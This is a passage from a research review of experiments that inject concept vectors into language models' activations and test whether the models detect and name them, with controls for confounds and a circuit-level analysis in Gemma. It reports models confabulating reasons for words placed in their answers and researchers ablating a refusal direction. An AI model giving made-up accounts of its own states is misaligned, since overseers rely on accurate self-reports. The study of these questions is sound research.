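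The explanation of the experiment mattered a lot. When Lindsey left it out and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20 to 42 percent, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested the model had recognised the concept. Simpler questions such as "What are you thinking about?" led to more mentions of the concept, though ordinary steering could explain those.

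### Distinguishing an injected concept from text

Each concept vector comes from the activations a word in the prompt produced, so injecting it might make the model behave as if it had read that word. Lindsey tested this by injecting an unrelated concept, such as "bread", at the tokens of a sentence. In separate versions of the prompt, the model had to either name the word it thought about while reading the sentence or repeat the sentence.

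A judge model matched the word to one of ten candidates, so chance was 10 percent, and the model being tested had to repeat the sentence exactly. All nine models did well above chance on the combined test, so the injection doesn't have to overwrite the text. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, and Opus 4.1 performed best at the same layer as in the main experiment. But the experiment doesn't require a model to notice an injection, and a bias towards saying "bread" would be enough to pass the first part. Removing the instruction to answer immediately made the Opus models much worse at the task.

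In another experiment, Lindsey asked the model for the word that came to mind on reading a sentence, but filled in the model's answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When Lindsey asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the "bread" vector at the earlier sentence, the model was more likely to accept the word as intentional and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of bread.

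Injecting a different concept didn't have the same effect, so the vector had to match the word. Injecting "bread" after the word had appeared, at the question about intention, didn't work either. The model's judgement therefore seems to depend partly on its activations from before the word, not only on whether the word fits the text. In Opus 4.1, the effect was strongest when the concept was injected slightly past the middle layer. Injecting at the layer that worked best for naming concepts was ineffective, which suggests that the two abilities use different mechanisms.

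Lindsey also used the concept vectors as readouts without injecting anything. Each model copied a sentence after being told either to think about a word unrelated to the sentence, such as "aquariums", or not to think about it. In every model, the activations aligned more strongly with the word's vector when the model was told to think about the word than when it was told not to. In most models, even the instruction not to think about the word raised the alignment above the level for unrelated words. When the prompt only mentioned the concept, as in "I don't often think about aquariums", the difference between positive and negative phrasings was much smaller or absent. The vectors therefore measure something that ordinary instructions can change.

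### Detecting, naming and seeing in vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images as well as text, so it can also wrongly report an injected concept as something in the picture. Reality monitoring is psychologists' term for the ability to distinguish perceived content from internally generated content. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in six open models.

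On each trial, the model received an image and filled in three fields: the main object it saw, whether it detected an injected thought, and a word for that thought. In the main condition, the image was plain grey and the researchers injected the concept only while the model wrote its answer. They made the concept vectors from text using Lindsey's method and set the injection strength relative to the length of the activation vector. They chose the layer and strength for each model using 50 concepts, then tested the model on another 100.

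Gemma-3-27B gave the clearest positive result. At layer 37 of 62 and a dose of 0.2, it detected an injection on 44.7 percent of trials across all 150 concepts. On 34.7 percent of all trials, it also named the concept without claiming to see it. This combined rate was 38 percent on the concepts the researchers used to choose the settings and 33 percent on the others, so selection inflated the overall rate only modestly. The model made 3 false claims of injection in 972 sham trials, and random vectors of the same length produced none.

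The researchers also measured how often steering alone produces the right word. They injected the same vectors but asked the model for the first word that came to mind, without mentioning injected thoughts. The table gives results as percentages of trials. A concept counts as named only if the model gave the exact word.

| Model | Detects concept vector | Detects random vector | Names concept | Names concept by steering alone |
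|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.7 | 0.0 | 31.3 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 28.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 21.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3 | 9.3 | 3.3 | 8.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.7 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30.0 | 21.3 | 5.3 | Not measurable |

Only Gemma named concepts more often when asked about injected thoughts than when asked just for a word. Qwen3-VL-8B detected concept vectors more often than Gemma did but rarely named the concepts. LLaVA didn't follow the format of the steering-only prompt.

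#### Depth and dose in Gemma

Gemma's success also depended on the dose and the layer. The model usually missed injections at a dose of 0.1, while doses of 0.4 or more could disrupt the answer format. No dose worked at layer 21. The best layer was about 60 percent of the way through the model, close to the position Lindsey found in Opus 4.1.

Multiplying raw vectors by a fixed number can also produce different relative doses at different layers. In Gemma, the average raw concept vector was 1.8 percent as long as the activation at layer 21 and 7.9 percent as long at layer 37, so a strength of 2 would give relative doses of about 0.04 and 0.16. If Claude's vectors grow with depth in the same way, part of the difference between layers at strength 2 comes from the dose. Dose can't fully explain the difference in Gemma, because Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used relative doses and still found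 a strong effect of depth.

#### Confusing an injected concept with the image

A higher dose also made Gemma's answers more likely to describe the injected concept as visible in the plain grey image. At layer 37, this happened on none of the trials at a dose of 0.1, 22.7 percent at 0.2 and 51 percent at 0.4. Raising the dose therefore gave the injection more influence on the answer but made the answer less accurate about where the concept came from.

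By contrast, detection fell from 44.7 to 15.3 percent when the image contained an object unrelated to the injected concept, and the rate at which the model correctly named the concept as a thought fell to 2.7 percent. At layer 33, the model could still detect the injection, but it correctly reported both the object and the injected concept on only 9 percent of trials.

Small changes to the prompt had effects just as large. Removing a sentence explaining that injected thoughts are separate from the image reduced the success rate from 34.7 to 10 percent and made Gemma report the concept as visible on 65 percent of trials. Asking about the injection before the image reduced success to zero, as did an introduction adapted from Lindsey's prompt. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in a text-only experiment, where giving a Qwen model a document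 arguing that AI introspection is possible raised its sensitivity to injections from 0.3 to 39.9 percent.

A zero under one prompt therefore doesn't mean that the model lacks the information. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues computed a direction that separated trials on which Gemma leaned towards reporting an injection from trials on which it leaned against. They then added this direction at a later layer. For the prompt that asked about the injection first, success rose from zero to 38.7 percent on concepts not used to compute the direction. The direction contained no information about which concept they had injected, so that information must still have been available. With the introduction adapted from Lindsey, adding the same direction produced more claims of detection but almost no correct reports, and Gemma still described the concept as visible on about half of the trials. With the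 standard prompt, adding the direction mostly produced false alarms.

The results also depended on where the vectors were injected. The researchers made another set of vectors from pictures and added them to the image tokens at layer 21. Gemma then reported seeing the concept on almost half of the trials but reported an injected thought on at most 2 percent. Random vectors at the same positions led it to report an injection on up to 46 percent of trials. Gemma could detect a meaningless disturbance in its processing of the image, but it treated an injected concept as part of the picture.

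Injecting a concept also affected ordinary image descriptions, where the task didn't mention injected thoughts. When the researchers injected a picture-based vector for an object that wasn't in the image, 87 percent of Gemma's captions for real photographs mentioned that object. No captions mentioned it when they injected nothing, a random vector or a vector for something else.

Lindsey's result on intended words did not hold in a similar test on Gemma. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues showed the model an image of an object and wrote the wrong name for it on the model's behalf. Gemma disowned the wrong word on 99 percent of trials. When they injected the matching concept beforehand, it accepted the word on at most 1.3 percent. The image may explain the different result, since it gave Gemma a simple way to check whether the word was right.

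### Newer frontier models

Lindsey's experiments predate the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a partial repeat on that model, using vectors from the Jacobian lens. The researchers started the model's answer with a claim to have detected an injected thought. When they injected nothing, the most likely word for the thought was "elephant". When they injected another word's vector during the user's turn, the model named that word instead in most trials. They measured how highly the model ranked the injected word where the answer names the thought. The result is therefore evidence about naming, and doesn't show how often Sonnet 4.5 would notice an injection on its own or claim to notice one in a sham trial.

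Researchers outside the leading companies can't settle this, because injection requires access to a model's activations. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated existing versions of the test on a wide range of models and called the results "fairly messy". Much of what looked like introspection had other explanations. Shiller acknowledges that outsiders can't test the models most likely to be able to introspect, but argues that researchers with access now have to show that those models are different.

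## What the model's report responds to: control experiments

A model can answer "yes" to a question about injected thoughts without having detected one. The injection might push it towards "yes" whatever the question. It might also cause a disturbance that the model can report without registering the concept, and an odd prompt might cause the same kind of disturbance. These explanations predict different results when experimenters change the question, the timing of the injection or the text. Most tests have used open models, because researchers can then read the probability of each possible answer instead of counting the model's answers.

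### A general push towards "yes"

Lindsey's check on unrelated questions counted "yes" answers, which can hide a large effect when the model starts from a confident "no". If the only options are "yes" and "no", the probability of "yes" depends on the difference between their logits, and it barely changes when that difference starts far below zero. Suppose an injection raises the difference by 3.2 on every question:

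| Question | Difference before | Difference after | "Yes" before | "Yes" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an injected thought? | −4.0 | −0.8 | 1.8% | 31% |
| Do penguins live at the North Pole? | −10.0 | −6.8 | 0.005% | 0.11% |

The injection affects both questions equally, but someone counting answers would see an effect only on the first.

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) compared the model's logits for "yes" and "no". They injected a concept into Llama-3.1-8B while it read a short sentence, then asked whether it had detected an injected thought. Without an injection, the logit for "no" was 3.96 higher than the logit for "yes". The researchers counted any rise in "yes" relative to "no" from this baseline as a detection, and by that measure the model scored 97.3 percent when they injected at the first layer and the highest strength. But the average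 rise was 3.19, so "no" was still higher on average. The same injections raised "yes" by 3.22 on unrelated questions such as "Is the Earth flat?"

Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the rises in "yes" on the two kinds of question differed by only 0.01 on average, and their correlation was 0.999. Injections from layer 8 onwards slightly lowered "yes" on both kinds of question, so the general effect doesn't always increase "yes".

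*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same correlation in the same model, with "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" as the unrelated question. The paper concludes that the model has no general bias because its average signal for the control was close to zero. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the correlation. If the score for detecting a thought rises and falls exactly with the score for an arithmetic question, the detection score carries no extra information about injected thoughts.

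An independent researcher repeated the comparison on 14 open models and found much more variation. On average, the rise for the detection question was again almost the same as for factual questions, but the difference ranged from +4.1 in a small Qwen model to −2.8 in a larger one. The researcher also asked questions whose correct answer is yes, such as whether the Earth is round. Results for individual models were mixed, but across questions, injection tended to shrink the gap between "yes" and "no", whichever the model favoured. Injection may make a model less certain, which looks like a push towards "yes" when the model starts from a confident "no".

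### "Yes" answers that depend on the format

A model that answers factual questions normally might still agree with anything that sounds like the injection experiment. Lederman and Mahowald tested this in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, where they repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.1-405B. Injection rarely produced a "yes" on most plain factual questions. They then kept the explanation that half of the trials would involve an intervention, but changed what the intervention was.

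At one of the settings where Qwen detected injections well, it answered on 29 percent of trials that it had hands it could feel, and on 16 percent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported detecting an injected thought more often, on roughly 30 to 60 percent of trials in this range of layers and strengths. The format therefore produces some false agreement, but not enough to account for all the reported detections.

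Another version showed the model a transcript of the experiment and asked whether the researcher had injected a thought into a different model. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes an explanation in which a steered model finds the text it is reading unusual and infers that something has happened. If so, it could make the same inference about the other model. Qwen and Llama had no evidence about the other model, but at many layers they reported an injection in it about as often as in themselves.

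At some early layers, the models reported injections in themselves much more often than in another model. In an earlier version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald took this as evidence of direct access to internal states. But the prompt asking about another model was much longer. When they asked Qwen about itself with a similarly long prompt, its rate of reports fell to about as low as when it was asked about another model, and they withdrew the interpretation. A shorter question about another model still produced fewer reports than the question about Qwen itself, but it used an unfamiliar format, so they no longer put much weight on the difference.

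### Asking about a different concept

The independent researcher also ran a concept-mismatch test, asking the model whether it detects an injected thought about a particular concept, such as oceans, while injecting either that concept or a very different one. A model that can read the content of the injection should favour "yes" more when the injected concept matches the one in the question.

None of the 14 models showed a significant difference, so their "yes" answers gave no evidence that they had detected the concept. However, models may detect concepts only in a narrow range of settings, as Gemma did in the vision-language study, and averaging over the test's seven depths and five strengths could hide such an effect. The test also measures only the "yes" answers, so it doesn't show whether a model could have named the concept.

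### Finding the altered sentence

Hahami and colleagues ran a second experiment on the same small Llama model, with a task where a general push towards "yes" couldn't help. They showed the model ten sentences, injected a concept into one, and tested whether the model could identify which one. To do this, they started the model's answer with a claim to have detected a thought and compared the logits for the numbers 1 to 10. Injecting into each sentence in turn, without changing the text, cancelled out any preference for a particular number.

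With injections at layer 2, the model chose the right sentence 88 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. This was the best of 77 combinations of layer and strength, but several others were also far above chance. With injections at layer 11 or later, accuracy fell to chance or below.

The model could also compare injection strengths. When Hahami and colleagues injected two sentences, one at strength 3 and the other at 7, it identified the stronger injection up to 83 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance. With strengths of 2 and 6, it was right 73 percent of the time at the same layer. They swapped the strengths between the sentences to control for position. So the model still carried information about where an injection was and how strong it was, even though its "yes" was uninformative.

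The drop at later layers may be partly due to injections being weaker relative to the activations, because the vectors had a fixed length and activations usually grow longer with depth. There are also fewer layers left to turn a later injection into an answer.

The prompt in the localisation test stated that an injection had taken place. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, added the option "none". Their prompts contained ten labelled words, and they injected a concept at one of the words or at none of them. They set the dose relative to the length of the activation. They read the answer from the logits for the first token, so the model couldn't draw on anything it had already written. The table gives average accuracy over six ways of labelling the words.

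| Model | Finds the injected position | Answers "none" when there is no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

The labels mattered a lot. When digits labelled the words in random order, Llama answered "none" on only 13 percent of trials without an injection. The accuracy figures come from the 300 concepts that were easiest to locate in separate calibration trials, so they don't describe concepts in general.

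In one control, the researchers typed the concept word into the list instead of injecting its vector, and the models rarely picked out its position. In another, they injected random vectors of the same length, and accuracy was below chance. So neither an out-of-place word nor the size of the disturbance is enough to explain the models' accuracy with concept vectors. But a model could locate an injection without identifying which concept it contains.

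### Switching the injection off before asking

In Lindsey's experiment, the injection continues while the model answers, so the vector can directly affect the words of the answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues prevented this by using the way transformers store information. As a transformer processes each token, it stores vectors called keys and values, which it uses through attention when processing later tokens.

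The researchers ran Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on a fixed opening exchange while injecting a concept at layers 21 to 42, and kept the keys and values stored during that pass. They then switched the injection off and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought in its previous message. They started the answer with "The answer is" and measured the probability that "yes" came next. The text was the same in injection and sham trials, and the model wrote nothing during the injection, so its answer couldn't be based on odd wording in its own output.

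| Information in the prompt | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the experiment | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| The same, plus a document on introspection in transformers | 0.8% | 39.9% |

The document explained how stored keys and values could give a model access to its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. False positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points. With this description of the experiment, other documents helped much less, including meaningless filler of the same length and a text about introspection in human psychology.

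#### Whether the effect is specific

On questions with obvious answers, the probability moved by less than 0.2 percentage points. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rise from 0.8 to 39.9 percent is a change of about 4.4 in log-odds, and the same change would raise a probability of 0.001 percent to only 0.08 percent.

Questions that the model found confusing, such as whether snakes have eyelids, are a better comparison because its answers to them start closer to the midpoint between "yes" and "no". The injection moved these answers by up to 25.8 points, and with some prompts it moved them more than the answer to the question about injected thoughts. With the document on introspection, the answer about injected thoughts moved most, by 39.1 points. Greater uncertainty could therefore explain part of the effect, but probably not all of it. Random vectors of the same length raised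 the probability of "yes" by 0.24 points on average over 16 prompts, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors.

In one case, these controls also showed that a rise in "yes" answers was not detection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues made a vector from the difference between Qwen and a version of it that fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned. Injecting this vector raised "yes" answers by an average of 2 points on the question about injections, but by 16.6 points on matters of opinion, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza.

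#### Which concept the model retains

The researchers also gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts and asked which one they had injected. They shuffled the list between trials, so a tendency to produce words about music, for example, wouldn't by itself lead the model to the right number. They then calculated the mutual information between the injected concept $i$ and the chosen concept $j$:

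$$I = \sum_{i,j} P(i,j)\,\log_2 \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

The mutual information between the injected concept and the model's choice is zero if the two are unrelated and 3.17 bits if the choice always identifies the concept. The document on introspection raised it from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. This reduced the remaining uncertainty from the equivalent of about six equally likely concepts to about four. Neither a push towards "yes" nor random noise would provide information about which concept was injected.

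The mean success rate over the nine concepts was 30 percent, against 11 percent for guessing, but the rate varied widely between concepts. With the document, the readout identified "programming" on 99.7 percent of trials and "truth" on 95.6 percent, but "cats" and "bread" on less than half a percent. It also often gave "programming" or "truth" when the researchers had injected another concept.

These figures come from applying the logit lens at layer 62 of 64, where the information peaked, with the "no injection" option removed. They therefore measure the information available inside the model, and its answers contained less. In a post about an earlier version of the work, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues report that Qwen struggled to name the concept without a list.

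Lederman and Mahowald object that the results show only that the injected concept persists. If a trace of "programming" remains in the stored keys and values, that word may seem the most familiar item on the list, even if the model does not represent having received an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit and claim only that the model can report which concept was injected, not that it monitors its own states.

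Comparing different prompts supports this narrower claim. Falsely telling Qwen that the researchers had fine-tuned its weights worked about as well as telling it the truth, so the model apparently couldn't identify the kind of intervention. Asking vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" often worked better than either, and a model could answer that question from the concept alone.

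The document's effect also varied between models. In Llama-3.3-70B, it lowered balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on injection and sham trials) from 75.2 to 37.9 percent, largely because the model then answered "yes" on 97 percent of sham trials.

### Noticing an injection but guessing "apple"

An injection might cause a model to say "yes" regardless of which concept was injected. Lederman and Mahowald argue that this happens in the two large models they tested. Qwen reported an injected thought in 53.9 percent of coherent answers at its best layer for detection, but named the right concept in at most 13.9 percent at any layer. Llama's highest rates were 31.7 percent for detection and 12.9 percent for naming the concept. Neither model made a false claim in the sham trials, but Qwen had only 30 of these and Llama 50.

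When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8 percent of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3 percent. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. If the models had partial access to the content, their errors should often have been close to the injected concept, such as "river" for "ocean".

The grading exaggerates this pattern. The grading model was told to accept any answer close in meaning to the injected concept, so it would probably have counted "river" as correct. The answers it marked wrong were therefore bound to look unrelated to the concept. But the grading doesn't explain why a single word accounted for three quarters of Qwen's errors.

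The source of "apple" is also unclear. When asked to name a word, Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97 percent, which suggests that it is a default answer. But Llama makes the same mistake without having this preference.

#### Separating detection from naming

If detection and naming depend on different processes, an experimenter should be able to change one more than the other. Lederman and Mahowald tried this in two ways. In one, they replaced the model's "Ok." after the instructions in the original prompt with the name of the concept they were about to inject, such as "Bread." This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11.4. In both models, naming improved more than detection at every layer, and there were still no false claims in sham trials.

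They also stopped the injection at the end of the question, before Qwen began to answer. Detection hardly changed, but at layers 50 to 90 the model mentioned the concept much less often, so many correct names at those layers seem to come from steering during the answer. At layers 20 to 40, stopping the injection made no significant difference to how often the model mentioned the concept. This range includes the early layers where the control questions gave the best evidence of detection, so the experiment supports separating detection from naming mainly at layers where the evidence for detection is weaker.

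#### When the right and wrong names appear

Lederman and Mahowald analysed when guesses appeared in Qwen's answers, using four early injection layers and two strengths, with the injection continuing throughout. "Apple" and other wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the answer. Correct names came later, after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and about 43 words at layer 35.

They then had another model grade 2,915 answers from layer 35, judging at each point in the text whether the answer had made a definite claim yet. Claims of detection came first, often in the opening word, followed by wrong names and then correct names. One would expect this order if Qwen detected a disturbance, then either gave a default word or wrote for long enough for the injection to steer it to the right one.

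A late correct name is also weaker evidence of introspection than an early one. By the 43rd word, the injection has influenced everything the model has written, and the model can use that text as a clue. But a late answer doesn't show that the concept was unavailable earlier. A model could have some information about the concept and still need several sentences for it to outweigh a strong preference for "apple".

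Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found something similar. Qwen2.5-Coder could pick some concepts from a list but struggled to name them freely. Across their 24 prompts, detection and identification had a correlation of 0.68 in that model, but the correlation was weak and not significant in two larger models. The two abilities may therefore share a mechanism in some models but not in others.

### Injections and unusual prompts

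A model that really does detect a disturbance might be detecting that someone changed its activations, or only that its current state is unusual. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel point out that Lindsey's design can't separate these explanations, because every injection both changes the activations and makes the model's state unusual, while sham trials do neither. Both explanations predict "yes" on injection trials and "no" on sham trials, so even perfect accuracy would not favour one over the other.

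In one control condition, only the prompt pushes the model towards a concept. The prompt includes about twenty differently worded statements that the model is obsessed with, for example, sushi, followed by an explanation of the experiment. These statements may put the model in an unusual state, but the experimenter adds nothing to its activations.

| Trial | Prediction if the model detects injections | Prediction if it detects anything unusual |
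|---|---|---|
| Sham | No | No |
| Injection | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt alone | No | Yes |

Four of the five open models often reported an injection on prompt-only trials. Gemma-3-27B did so on 48.5 percent of them, but on only 10.9 percent of trials with a real injection. Llama-3.1-8B reported an injection on 32.9 percent of prompt-only trials and 35.8 percent of real ones. The fifth model, Qwen2.5-72B, hardly ever reported an injection.

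Because this version of the test gave the models no way to report that the prompt had influenced them, Singh and colleagues ran another version with three options. The table shows the percentage of trials on which Llama-3.1-70B chose each option under one wording of the instructions.

| Trial | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sham | 66.1 | 11.7 | 22.3 |
| Injection | 21.5 | 40.2 | 37.6 |
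| Prompt alone | 55.0 | 17.3 | 27.7 |

Singh and colleagues treat this as a failure because the model labeled real injections as each of the two kinds of intervention almost equally often. It chose "injection" more than twice as often on injection trials as on prompt-only trials, but most of that gap arose because it reported an intervention of either kind more often on injection trials. When it reported an intervention, it chose "injection" 52 percent of the time on injection trials and 38 percent on prompt-only trials, so any ability to tell the two kinds apart was weak. With the other wording, it performed near chance.

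#### What the prompt-only condition shows

The results undermine the claim that these models' reports are specific to changes in their activations. They are less informative about whether the models have any access to their internal states. An insistent prompt about sushi also changes a model's activations, so a model that accurately detected an unusually active "sushi" representation would respond to both the prompt and an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues argue that a model that confuses the two may have access to the concept without knowing where it came from. Singh and colleagues agree that knowing the source of a state is a different ability from representing it.

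In the three-option test, a model could also identify the prompt-only trials just by reading the prompt, but Llama-3.1-70B chose "nothing" on 55 percent of them. A lack of access to its activations can't explain these errors. They suggest that the model doesn't apply the three categories reliably, which makes its mistakes on injection trials harder to interpret.

The two interventions may also have differed in strength. In Gemma, the prompt produced over four times as many reports of an injection as the injection did. A fairer comparison would match them by how much each makes the model talk about the concept.

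Zou and colleagues reply to the objection differently, by counting the detection of an anomaly as introspection if the report depends on an internal change that the text doesn't reveal and that doesn't translate directly into an answer. Their experiment with typed concept words is a small version of the prompt-only condition, and the models did respond differently to text and injections. But one ordinary word in a list is a much weaker manipulation than twenty sentences about an obsession.

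Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in the strong sense requires the model to represent its own state as a state. They give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeds a certain length. The rule could detect injections reliably without introspecting in this sense. To test whether a model uses such a rule, an experimenter could create long activations without an injection, and inject concepts without making the activations longer.

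Images can act as an accidental prompt-only condition. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues reworded their instructions, Gemma-3-27B reported an injected thought on 93 percent of trials with a picture of an object and no injection. The thoughts it reported were associations with the object, such as "temptation" for an apple and "loyalty" for a dog. With the standard wording, InternVL3.5-8B made similar claims for 150 of 151 pictures but none for a plain grey image. Sham trials with only a neutral input would not have revealed these errors.

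### Confounds and controls

The table matches each confound to a control and to the studies that used it.

| Confound | Control | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| General push towards "yes", or towards uncertainty | Ask unrelated questions during the same injection and compare logits as well as answers | Lindsey (answers only), Hahami and colleagues, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Lederman and Mahowald, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* |
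| Agreement with anything in the format of the experiment | Keep the format but ask about another model or an impossible experience | Lederman and Mahowald |
| "Yes" without information about the concept | Ask about one concept while injecting another | Independent test on 14 open models |
| "Yes" without information about the injection's location | Ask which sentence or word the experimenter altered | Hahami and colleagues, Zou and colleagues |
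| Direct effect of the injection on the answer | Stop the injection before the answer, or inject only into earlier text | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Lederman and Mahowald, Hahami and colleagues, Zou and colleagues |
| Greater tendency to produce the concept word | Use a shuffled numbered list, or ask for any word without mentioning injections | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues |
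| Default guesses | Examine the wrong names, or score answers against unrelated labels | Lederman and Mahowald, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues |
| Disruption of any kind | Inject random vectors of the same length | Lindsey (longer vectors), Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Zou and colleagues, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues |
| Reaction to unusual input | Present the concept through text alone | Singh and colleagues, Zou and colleagues |

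## Tracing the path from the injected concept to the report

Control experiments compare a model's answers under different conditions. Researchers can also follow the injected vector through the layers, changing one component at a time to see which changes affect the answer. If the vector simply pushes the model towards "yes", the model should detect the concepts whose vectors point in a "yes" direction. If the model reads something about its own state, some components between the injection and the answer should respond to the injection, and the answer should depend on them.

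### One "yes" direction or many

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a search for such components in Gemma-3-27B. The researchers used Lindsey's prompt and recipe with 500 concepts, usually injecting at layer 37 of 62 with a strength of 4. They measured detection by comparison with sham trials. They measured naming separately, by beginning the model's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and checking whether it continued with the right concept. This method can measure naming even for concepts that the model never claims to detect.

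The model detected 242 of the 500 concepts on at least 32 percent of trials, and the rest less often. The researchers subtracted the average vector of the poorly detected concepts from that of the well-detected ones to get a direction. They then replaced each well-detected concept's component along this direction with that of a poorly detected concept, and detection fell from 66.1 to 39.0 percent. When they kept that component and replaced the rest of the vector instead, detection fell to 44.4 percent. Detection therefore depends on the rest of the vector almost as much as on this direction.

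Another test injected the difference between two concept vectors, A minus B, and its opposite, B minus A. At most one of these directions can point towards "yes". Yet both triggered detection for 23.3 percent of pairs of well-detected concepts, compared with 3.2 percent of pairs of poorly detected ones. This is good evidence against a purely linear push towards "yes". It doesn't rule out a general loss of confidence in "no", which both directions could cause. But in the vision-language study by Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors never led the same model to report an injection.

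### Features that hold back a "yes"

The researchers next replaced the output of each MLP after the injection with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing the output of the MLP at layer 45 lowered detection the most, from 39.0 to 24.2 percent. Doing the same to whole attention layers had little effect.

The researchers used transcoders to look inside the MLPs. Transcoders are networks that imitate an MLP with a large set of features, only a few of them active at once. One group of features, called gates, pushes the answer towards "no". Gates are most active without an injection and become less active as an injection gets stronger. When the researchers restored the top-ranked gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. When they copied the gates' reduced activity into sham trials, the model reported an injected thought on up to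 25.1 percent of them. Features that push directly towards "yes" made no clear difference in either test.

Gemma's "yes" therefore seems to come largely from a weakened default "no". Naming depends less on the gates, since restoring them lowered the naming rate only from 57.7 to 46.2 percent. Detection also peaks with injections at middle layers, while naming keeps improving towards the late ones. These differences agree with Lederman and Mahowald's behavioural evidence that detection and naming are partly separate processes.

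A much larger group of earlier features, the evidence carriers, reduces the gates' activity. Each carrier's activity rises steadily with the dose along its preferred direction. Some carriers are specific to a concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite". Others normally respond to interjections in informal text.

A simplified example shows how features that rise steadily can produce a gate that falls in both directions. Let $x$ be the dose along some direction, with negative values for subtracting the vector:

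$$c_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad c_2 = \max(0, -x), \qquad g = \max(0,\; 3 - c_1 - c_2)$$

Here $c_1$ and $c_2$ are carriers and $g$ is the gate. The gate's activity is 3 without an injection and 1 at a dose of either 2 or −2. A single linear score could not decrease as the dose moves away from zero in both directions.

Removing all the carriers that feed the most important gate roughly doubled the gate's activity during an injection, as this account predicts. The gate's activity is less closely tied to the model's answer. Injection reduced it even for the concept "monuments", which the model never detected, and its correlation with detection was only −0.23. There are hundreds of thousands of carriers, and removing the top-ranked ones lowered detection only modestly.

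It isn't clear how specific the gates are to questions about injected thoughts. Many are active around negative answers in ordinary text. If they promote "no" whatever the question, an injection that suppresses them should also raise "yes" on unrelated questions. Hahami and colleagues found this effect in a smaller model. The circuit would then explain how the model says "yes", but the "yes" would be poor evidence that the model had detected an injected thought.

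### Where the default "no" comes from

The base version of Gemma reported an injection on 42.3 percent of sham trials and about 40 percent of injection trials, so its reports did not indicate whether a concept had been injected. Its main gate also responded much more weakly to injections. Training after the text-prediction stage therefore seems to build much of the mechanism.

To find out which part of that training matters, the researchers tested OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model whose developers released a saved version from each stage. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, the model still made many false claims. These almost disappeared after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other.

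The researchers then trained the pre-DPO version further on 5,000 pairs. With standard DPO, the detection rate was 14.4 percentage points above the false-alarm rate. With training on the preferred answers alone, it was 13.5 points below, so the improvement seems to come from the contrast between preferred and rejected answers. The subject of the answers mattered little, since removing any one subject area from the training data preserved the effect. Why training on contrasts produces gates is still unknown.

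Some post-training also suppresses detection. The researchers suspected that models learn to deny having thoughts when they learn to refuse requests, so they removed a refusal direction from Gemma by projection. At a strength of 2, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 percent. The model both detected and named the concept in 24.1 percent of trials, up from 4.6 percent. The gates remained after this removal, so they are not simply refusal features.

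The researchers got an even larger gain by training a single vector and adding it to the output of one MLP on every trial. They trained it on 400 concepts, using the correct answer for each trial. On 100 other concepts, with the vector added at layer 29, detection rose by 74.7 percentage points and detection with correct naming by 54.7, without any false alarms. Because the vector is the same on every trial, it can't contain information about whether a concept was injected or which one, so that information must already have been available in the model. A low detection rate in an ordinary test is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing. But the researchers trained the vector on this task, so the gain shows what the model can learn to report rather than what it would report by default.

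### Whether to report an injection, and where

Transcoders only approximate the original network, and a judge model graded Gemma's answers. Zou and colleagues avoided both problems by intervening on the model's own attention heads and reading answers directly from the logits. In their task, the model picks which of ten labelled words has an injection, or answers "none".

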